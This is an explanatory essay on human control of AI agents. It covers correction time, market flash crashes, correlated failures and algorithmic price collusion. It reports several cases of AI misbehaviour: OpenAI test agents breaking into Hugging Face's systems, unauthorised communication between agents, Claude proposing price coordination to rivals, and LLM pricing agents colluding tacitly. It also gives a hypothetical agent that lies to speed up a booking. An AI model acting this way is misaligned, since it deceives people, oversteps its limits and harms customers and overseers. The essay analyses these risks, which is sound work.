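# Can people keep control of AI agents? Speed, scale, accountability and democratic oversight

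## What are AI agents, and what does it mean to lose control of them?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions toward a goal, using software tools, without a person directing each step. A typical agent in 2026 combines a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, with software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one.

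Suppose a homeowner's boiler breaks down. If she asks a chatbot for help, it lists some likely faults and perhaps drafts an email to a heating engineer, which she then has to send herself. She could instead give an agent access to her email, calendar and bank card, and tell it to get the boiler fixed this week for under £200. The agent looks up engineers nearby, writes to three of them, reads the replies, checks the possible times against her calendar, accepts an offer of £160 and pays a £40 deposit. It takes perhaps a dozen actions from her single instruction, and one of them spends money that she may not get back.

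Delegation means giving an agent the authority to act for a person or organisation, called the principal. Here the principal is the homeowner. Human oversight means people watching what an agent does, with the power to refuse, stop or change it. The homeowner might exercise it through an approval prompt, a request for her permission before the agent pays. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The heating engineer has this duty, since he can lose his fee or face a claim in court. The agent can produce an explanation, but it has no fee to lose, so the consequences have to fall on some person or company.

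If the agent misreads a date and books the wrong Thursday, that is an ordinary malfunction. But suppose it falsely tells the engineer that there is a newborn in the house to get an earlier visit. The homeowner wanted a quick repair, but didn't want the agent to lie to get one. This looks more like misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend.

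Agents vary in how much freedom they have. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues mainly against systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set, which could let them override human control. It favors semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. The homeowner's agent is semi-autonomous as long as the spending limit holds.

### What control consists of

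Control here means the practical ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse the result while that still matters. These four abilities come from *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which adds that the person who has them must have something to lose by not using them.

The homeowner detects a problem when she sees the receipt for the deposit. She challenges the decision by asking why the agent chose this engineer, and she needs an answer she can check. She stops the agent by withdrawing its access to her card, and she reverses the result by cancelling the visit and getting the £40 back. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. For example, she may not read the receipt until Friday, after the engineer's visit. Correction time is the time from an agent's first harmful act until someone has noticed it, decided what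 to do and stopped it. Control depends on whether the correction time is shorter than the time it takes for the damage to become permanent.

Some actions have results that nobody can reverse. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people control such an action only if someone can prevent or limit it before the point of no return. An approval prompt is therefore important before a non-refundable payment but hardly matters before a calendar entry.

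In a household one person holds all four abilities, but in an organisation they are split among different people, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues separate technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that people can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should.

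A housing company with 4,000 flats might use an agent to decide which repair requests come first. A software engineer there can shut the agent down with a single command, so technical control is intact. But the engineer never sees the tenants' complaints, the staff who answer them do not know that an agent sets the order, and the director who could order a halt reads a summary only every three months. As a result, nobody at the company is in a position to say that the agent should be stopped.

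Institutional control depends on technical control, since a director's order to halt has no effect if the agent keeps running. But technical control can exist without institutional control. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct of September 2026 forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call that the right rule for the machine but say it leaves open who holds the switch and who decides to use it. They find the same gap around the companies that build the most advanced models, because those companies also make the decisions, outside evaluators can examine and warn but not stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

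### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published a brief after agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief uses the term "loss of control" for situations in which people have no reliable way to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or stop it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions that could together produce it, and said all three had been present that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems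 will stay controllable.

That definition is about the relation between people and a machine. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to get done. For them, a person or group is in control when it can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals would not come about anyway. (Nobody controls the sunrise, however reliably it arrives.) They list four requirements:

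- an ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. One of the paper's examples is a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. Every system that produced the fakes may have done what its user asked, and the user could have switched it off at any time. The panel's definition would not count this as a loss of control, but Chin and colleagues' definition would, because the court can no longer reliably do what it exists to do. They add that one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. For example, the homeowner can lose control of a single booking while still controlling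 her house.

Such a broad meaning makes "loss of control" of little use for ranking dangers, because it covers both the overthrow of human government and an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. Chin and colleagues, who give the chatbot as an example, acknowledge that scenarios of this kind have existed for a long time. It seems better to keep "loss of control" for the panel's narrower meaning, and to ask Chin and colleagues' question, who can still achieve what, about the cases in which the agents obey.

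### Three routes

Most people could end up without control in three different ways, and only one of them fits the panel's definition.

The first is misalignment, in which agents act against the people who operate them. A House of Lords Library briefing for the UK Parliament reports that experts disagree over when, if ever, "active loss of control" will become a significant risk, since nobody knows how quickly the relevant capabilities will advance or whether AI systems would use them. Partly for that reason, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on factors outside the model, beginning with how people use a system and the environment in which they run it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the whole framing. He approves of a line in the panel's earlier report that traces harm primarily to decisions about design and deployment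 but, as his title indicates, thinks the rest erases human responsibility. The objection is partly fair, because somebody chose the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped. But no person directed the individual steps of the break-in, and a description that leaves out the agents' conduct misses what was new about it.

In capture, by contrast, the agents follow instructions, but those instructions come from a few people. Power concentration means a shift of economic, political or military power to a small group, and agents could cause it by doing work for which rulers and owners have so far needed many people's cooperation. A reliable off switch does not protect against this if the wrong person controls it. Work on making agents obedient may reduce the risk from misalignment while also making agents more useful to someone trying to usurp power.

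People can also give control away. They hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until the director of the housing company still signs the repair policy but could not explain how it works or run the service without the agent. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that this happens across the economy, culture and the state, step by step and without a sudden takeover. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that control "is not taken by AI but given away, one delegation at a time". That is too strong as a general claim, given the break-in at Hugging Face, but it describes the housing company well. People could also hand over control deliberately. In December 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #197* that many people had come out against "handoverism", the idea of giving the future over to AI, but warned that strong forces would still push toward a handover once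 somebody builds a superintelligence.

The routes to losing control can reinforce one another. Staff who have stopped checking an agent's work, for example, will be slow to notice if it starts acting against them. Still, different arguments about agents concern different routes, and evidence for one route often doesn't support another.

| Claim | Route on which it depends |
|---|---|
| Agents evade monitoring or resist being stopped | Misalignment |
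| A leader no longer needs officials, soldiers or workers who could refuse an order | Capture |
| People lose skill, income or influence although every agent does its job | Control given away |
| Elected bodies can no longer check those who govern | Capture or control given away |
| Nobody answers for the harm an agent does | Mainly control given away; misalignment makes it worse |
| Agents act too fast, or in too great a number, for anyone to step in | Any of the three |

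The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, classifying loss of control under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks.

### How capable agents are in late 2026

None of this would be pressing if agents could manage only short errands. The best-known measure of what they can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and is called the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, largely in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *p* the agent's chance of success, the curve has the form

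log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted for each agent. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side is zero. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it equals log 4.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person, not how long the agent works alone. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

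The newest figures date from 20 November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

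The working-week figure should be treated with caution. In May 2026, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added longer tasks, but the times humans would need for them are estimates, and Kinniment and colleagues say in the full title of their post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

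Agents also do worse on tasks where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful.

The sharpest objection concerns ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own research to calculate that agents there reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to the task, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave METR's estimates about three times higher.

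TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents are therefore far less dependable than the headline horizon suggests, but they are improving quickly on real work too. Their low reliability does little to ease concerns about control, because an agent that fails at its task has usually taken actions along the way.

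AI systems are already widely used, though the best counts do not separate agents from other systems. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more in February 2026, including users of plain chatbots. Some firms use agents heavily, though OpenAI, which builds them, is not a typical example. TechRadar reports that median daily spending on coding agents among OpenAI's researchers rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and reached $23,000 at the 90th percentile. The agents still frequently needed close supervision, because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

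## What changes when agents act faster than people can decide?

The worry about speed is that agents can do harm faster than people can correct it. How much they do before someone stops them depends on the three parts of the correction time:

harm before correction = harmful acts per unit of time × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a clerk at the housing company decides 10 repair requests an hour and gets 1% of them harmfully wrong, which is 0.1 harmful decisions an hour. If her colleagues need half an hour to notice a mistake, decide what to do and stop her, the formula gives an average of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 harmful decisions in that time, not counting the first. So about one time in twenty, she makes a second harmful mistake before they stop her.

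Suppose an agent has the same error rate but takes 10 actions a second. It commits 0.1 harmful acts a second, so over half an hour, or 1,800 seconds, the formula gives 180 harmful acts. That is 3,600 times the clerk's harm, because the agent acts 3,600 times faster and people react no faster than before. To reduce the harm to the clerk's level, people would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent within half a second, or cut its error rate to one in 360,000.

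Ten actions a second is fast for a single agent today, because the language model usually needs more than a tenth of a second to produce each step. But one step can run a program that sends a thousand emails. The formula also assumes that errors arrive at a steady rate, whereas software tends to repeat a mistake every time the same case comes up, so there may be no errors for weeks and then very many.

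A slow agent can do just as much damage as a fast one if nobody checks its work. An agent that worked day and night at the clerk's pace would make about 216 harmful decisions in the 90 days between the housing director's summaries, more than the fast agent makes in half an hour. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small real case in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The machine had lost money by the end of the month, and the losses did not depend on Claude acting quickly.

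The formula works less well when nobody can undo the acts. Suppose one in a thousand of the fast agent's harmful acts is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a tenant's records. Over 180 harmful acts, the chance of at least one irreversible act is about one in six. Cutting the correction time from 30 minutes to three lowers the chance to under 2%. But the correction time starts at the first harmful act, so if that act is the irreversible one, even a stop half a second later comes too late to prevent it.

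### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading is the best-documented precedent, because exchanges record every trade. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the account at length and adds an analysis of the trading records.

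At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Such a program sells faster when volume rises, and volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. At first other traders bought the contracts, including high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. But over 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the price of the E-Mini fell 5.1%.

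By 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes the E-Mini rose 6.4%. Nobody had to decide to halt trading as prices fell, because the exchange had set the trigger in advance.

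The cause is still disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied that the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline and did more than half of its trading while prices were rising. CME was defending a customer and its own market, but the second figure is consistent with the official account, in which the program had sold fewer than half of its contracts when the recovery began. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at the best price before slower traders could.

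The two sides agree that the pause was useful. CME credits it with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel their orders, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind. A single episode is not enough to prove that prices would have kept falling without it. The pause also covered only one market. Some individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by 60% or more from those a few minutes earlier.

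### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an incident two years later at a single firm. Knight, a large US stockbroker, accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

A Knight technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer registered when an order was complete. When the market opened, the old code started up and kept sending orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. It lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

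Knight had problems in all three parts of the correction time. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy.

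Knight also had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which started the old code on those as well. In terms of the formula, they tried to shorten the correction time but increased the rate of harm.

The SEC concluded that, without proper controls, speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Knight's losses support this conclusion. They are weaker evidence that people cannot control fast machines, because the remedies were simple. A second technician checking the installation could have caught the missed server. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but none linked to the firm's overall exposure. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under a rule that already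 required brokers to have such limits (SEC, 2013).

### From trading programs to general-purpose agents

Much of this also applies to AI agents. If an agent repeats an error at speed, it will do more damage the longer people take to stop it. Staff watching a screen will struggle to keep up, and a hurried fix can make things worse. But markets have three advantages that most agents' work lacks.

The E-Mini trades on a single exchange, which could halt all trading in it at once. A general-purpose agent may use one company's email, another's bank and a third's servers, and nobody can cut it off from all three. Stopping it is more like stopping trade in the individual shares that kept falling on 6 May. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that groups of agents now work across organisations, while the legal questions this raises are answered slowly and after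 the fact, if at all.

Prices also make trouble easier to detect. A simple program can watch for a 5% fall, but there is no equivalent number for an agent that misleads a tenant. According to the defence publication War on the Rocks, unauthorised communication between agents at OpenAI was visible from May 2026, but the company did not recognise its significance until July.

Exchanges can also cancel trades made at clearly mistaken prices. After the flash crash, CME called for uniform standards for these cancellations. An email can't be undone in the same way once the recipient has read it. Even in markets, cancellation has limits, as Knight's loss indicates.

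Regulators are less equipped to oversee AI agents than the SEC was to oversee trading. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators oversee AI systems only intermittently and lack the tools to step in while an agent is acting. But most work doesn't need to happen at trading speed. An agent booking a boiler repair can wait a minute for someone to approve the deposit without making the repair any worse, so the people who deploy agents could often just slow them down.

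### Why rivals give up decision time

Competition can discourage people from slowing agents down, because a company whose agents wait for approval may lose orders to one whose agents do not. The best-known version of this argument concerns autonomous weapons and comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he compared these weapons to trading programs, which act within milliseconds and leave people no chance to intervene. He asked whether fighting between such weapons could become a "flash war", escalating too fast for people to control.

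Scharre's view, as summarised by his interviewer Rodriguez, is that militaries do not necessarily want to remove people from these decisions, but competitive pressure pushes them to do it. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if competitors built "Terminators" that decided faster but badly.

Two navies might each give an officer 60 seconds to confirm a threat before a ship fires. If one navy cuts this to one second, the other could lose a ship while its officer is still checking, so it makes the same cut. Neither navy is then faster than the other, and officers in both have almost no time to recognise a false alarm.

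How hard this is to escape depends on what each navy would do if it trusted the other. If both would keep the minute for an officer to decide, a credible promise could be enough, though it would be hard to make one credible because a ship that waits for an officer looks much the same from outside as one that does not. Trust does not help if each navy would cut the time anyway because the faster side wins.

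The danger of accidental escalation comes from how the two sides' systems interact, even if each follows its rules. One ship fires at a false alarm, the other side's system treats the shot as an attack and returns fire, and the first system then faces a real attack. Neither navy can rehearse this exchange beforehand because it does not have the other's software. The digital rights group EFF considers such interactions impossible to model and sees a serious risk of accidental conflict. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has the same concern about AI systems that support commanders' decisions, and wants militaries to copy the safeguards that financial regulators adopted after 2010.

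Trading halts would be difficult to copy in warfare because nobody can pause both sides of a battle. An exchange can pause all traders together, so no trader falls behind by stopping, but a navy that pauses alone leaves its ships exposed to attack.

Still, the case for a flash war rests mostly on analogy. Scharre's example of a runaway interaction comes from a stock market. A clash at sea would probably also require slower political decisions before it became a war. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (CNAS, 2018) describes the "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decisions, as speculation by Chinese military academics, not something they have observed.

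Giving people more time to decide is not always better. The Economist's *Once were warriors*, a review of Scharre's book, raises the possibility that weapons with limited autonomy, working alongside human-controlled ones, could analyse a situation better in a split second than people, who get frightened, angry and tired. The incentive to cut decision time seems real, but it is much less certain how often doing so would lead to disaster.

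### Faster defence and halts set in advance

Software can also notice a problem and stop an agent far sooner than a person could. Blycha and colleagues mention a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA that keeps each agent inside a closed environment and can quarantine an agent from separate hardware if it tries to leave.

People can also make some decisions before an emergency. US share markets halt for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra prompted by the halts of 9 March 2020. Regulators and exchanges could debate these thresholds for months beforehand without delaying the response, because a computer applies them at once. This is a good answer to the claim that fast systems must escape human judgement, and the five-second halt of 2010 supports it.

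But a halt only gives people more time to respond. The Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Halted by ‘Circuit Breaker’* (1990) reports that S&P 500 futures kept falling after a two-minute halt that August and nearly reached the next limit before recovering. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short if major news broke.

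People who set up a way to halt an agent must also know which failures to watch for. An article in Defense One (2015) proposed "human circuit breakers" to halt autonomous weapons that begin to fail, but warned that testers can protect a system only against risks they know about.

That limit has a large effect in the formula. Suppose an automatic monitor recognises nine of ten equally common kinds of fault in the fast agent and stops it within two seconds. Each of those faults leads to 0.2 harmful acts. People still need half an hour to stop the agent when the tenth kind occurs, which leads to 180 harmful acts. The average is about 18 per fault. The monitor has made correction 900 times faster for most faults but reduced the harm only tenfold, and 99% of the remaining harm comes from the kind of fault nobody anticipated.

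## What changes when thousands of agents act at once?

A large number of agents can cause trouble even if each one works at a human pace. Together they can take more actions than people have time to check, and copies of the same agent can all fail on the same day. Their combined actions can also produce a result that nobody chose, even when each agent follows its instructions.

The number of agents can grow quickly because software is easy to copy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a developer can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of instances. A housing company has to recruit a second clerk, but it can start a second agent in minutes.

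### More actions than people can check

Suppose the housing company runs 50 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, or 3,000 in total. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, or 4% of them. Checking every action would take 25 reviewers, one for every two agents, and would use up much of the labour the agents save.

A 4% sample is good at revealing common faults. If 1% of the actions are harmful and the reviewer picks at random, she has a 70% chance of seeing at least one harmful action in the first hour and a 97% chance within three hours. But the agents take about 30 harmful actions an hour, and she sees only one or two of them. If they take just one an hour, she will miss about 24, on average, before she sees the first. These figures assume that she recognises a harmful action when she sees it, which people often don't.

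She can do better than picking at random if the company lets calendar entries through and sends her only large payments and deletions. If these make up less than 4% of the actions, she can check them all. This works when someone can tell in advance which actions are dangerous, but a misleading message to a tenant looks much like any other message. People outside the company can run out of time too, such as staff at a council office that receives thousands of political messages written by agents.

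*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by Australia's industry department, includes this saturation of oversight among the failures it examines. A second AI model could check all 3,000 actions, but it would help only if it didn't have the same blind spots as the first.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail each day, and the number is between 3 and 20 on more than 99% of days. Now suppose all 1,000 are copies of one model with a single flaw, which an unusual input triggers about one day in a hundred. All the agents fail on the day that input appears, and none fail on the other days.

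Both cases average 10 failures a day, but staff who can fix 50 a day will almost never fall behind with the independent agents. With the copies, they have nothing to fix for months and then need 20 days to deal with the failures from a single day. Testing the copies is also less informative, because a company that tries them out for 30 days has a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If *N* agents each fail with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' failures (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the typical distance of a day's failures from the average is

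standard deviation = √( *N* *p* (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) *ρ*) )

For the 1,000 agents, this is about 3 if *ρ* is 0 and about 99 if *ρ* is 1. If *ρ* is only 0.1, it is about 32, ten times the figure for independent agents. Using a mixture of models therefore helps much less if their failures are even slightly correlated.

There is some evidence that different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but also between more accurate models. A company that uses one supplier's model to check another's may therefore get a less independent check than it hoped for, especially if it picks the most accurate model. However, exam questions are only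 a rough guide to how agents fail at work, and some of the agreement may arise because one wrong answer is more plausible than the others.

One advantage of identical agents is that a single correction repairs them all. But a faulty change can spread the same way, as it did at Knight Capital when technicians changed the software on seven working servers and made the losses worse.

### Outcomes that no agent was told to produce

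Agents can also fail as a group even when none of them has a flaw. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple programs on Amazon in 2011 that kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both sellers were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. Two simple rules can produce such a spiral. If one program always sets its price 0.2% below its rival's, and the rival always sets its price 25% above the first program's, a $100 book reaches $24 million after about 56 rounds. Each rule might make sense against a seller with a fixed price.

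Hammond and colleagues divide such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but their actions don't fit together, as when two of the housing company's agents each send a plumber to the same flat. Conflict arises between agents with different goals, for example if two landlords' agents keep outbidding each other for the only plumber in town. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as plumbers' agents jointly keeping prices high.

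The framework also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- unequal information;
- network effects, which include failures shared by similar agents;
- competitive or training pressures that favour bad behaviour;
- feedback loops and other unstable dynamics;
- difficulty in making promises that others can trust;
- abilities or goals that only the group has;
- new openings for attackers.

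Hammond and colleagues conclude that making every agent faithful to its principal is not enough, because the principals may have opposing interests. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) makes a related point about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, comparing assessing individual AI models to supervising individual banks before the financial crisis.

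### Can pricing agents learn to overcharge?

Collusion is the best-studied of these failures, partly because prices are easy to measure. In the standard experiment, two sellers with similar products each choose a price in every round, without knowing what the other will choose. With the numbers that the main experiments below use, the share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

*q*₁ = e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / ( e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1 )

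where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs $1 to make. If each seller sets the price that earns it the most in that round, given the other's price, both end up at about $1.47. This is the competitive level. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about $1.92.

Two independent sellers would both like to charge $1.92, but each is tempted to undercut the other. If one cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92, it earns about 21% more in that round and its rival earns about 40% less. If the rival retaliates and both prices fall to $1.47, each earns about 34% less than it did at $1.92, so the seller that cut first loses more in one round of the price war than it gained. Sellers that expect retaliation can therefore keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

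Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each price has worked in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. In experiments of 1,000 sessions each, they typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The effect weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four.

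The punishments make the evidence of collusion convincing. High prices alone would not have proved it, because programs that had failed to learn might also charge too much. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which would be impractical for most real businesses.

Language models don't have this limitation, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. The agents saw the prices of the last 100 rounds, wrote notes for their next turn, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two sets of instructions. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both. They were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they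 mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, and in the first case profits came close to those of a monopoly.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' notes affected their prices. They reran an earlier round after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent set a substantially higher price. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices, but only by about 5% of the monopoly markup. An August 2026 update of the paper reports similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

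Those agents could communicate only through their prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in which agents had other ways to communicate. Andon Labs used it to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed common price levels to its rivals and later noted that the coordination had worked.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it responded to competitors. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, the researchers used how widely each station's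 brand had adopted it to predict whether that station would.

Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that adopting pricing software raised stations' margins by about 15%. A margin is the gap between the price and the station's costs, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations set better prices. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none had.

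Once all the stations in an area had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This looks like the retaliation in the experiments. It doesn't prove wrongdoing, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any petrol or software company behaved anti-competitively. The software also predates today's language-model agents.

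These results raise a problem of control even though every seller can switch its agent off. A seller whose agent overcharges sees only good profits, so it has no reason to suspect a fault. Customers pay the higher prices but cannot see or change the agent's instructions.

### Does a mixture of agents protect customers?

Most of the early experiments used identical sellers, but real sellers differ in their aims, data and software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these differences one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used open models from the DeepSeek-R1 family for most tests and repeated some with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far prices ended up above or below the competitive level.

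| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 models | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents told to value long-run profit | +22% | +57% |
| One values long-run profit, one only immediate profit | +10% | +36% |
| One has less access to its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| A larger and a smaller model | +21% | not tested |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | +2% to +8% | not tested |
| Three long-run agents | +36% | not tested |
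| Five long-run agents | +3% | not tested |
| Two long-run agents told to avoid collusion | not tested | −29% |

Some differences between agents matter more than others. A Q-learning program did not respond to the language model's attempts to hold prices steady, so their prices stayed near the competitive level. The larger and smaller models, by contrast, colluded about as well as two models of the same size, with the larger one leading and the smaller following.

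Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, but their GPT-5-mini results make that look too optimistic. Pairs of GPT-5-mini agents charged less when their aims or data differed, but still more than two identical DeepSeek agents. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only five runs. Instructing the agents to avoid collusion was much more effective, bringing prices down almost to cost. However, sellers have little reason to add that instruction, and regulators would find it hard to check.

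How a seller connects the model to the market also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market where products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They first paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible combinations. After ten million rounds, 25 of the pairs had reached competitive prices. This seriously limits how far Calvano and colleagues' result generalises.

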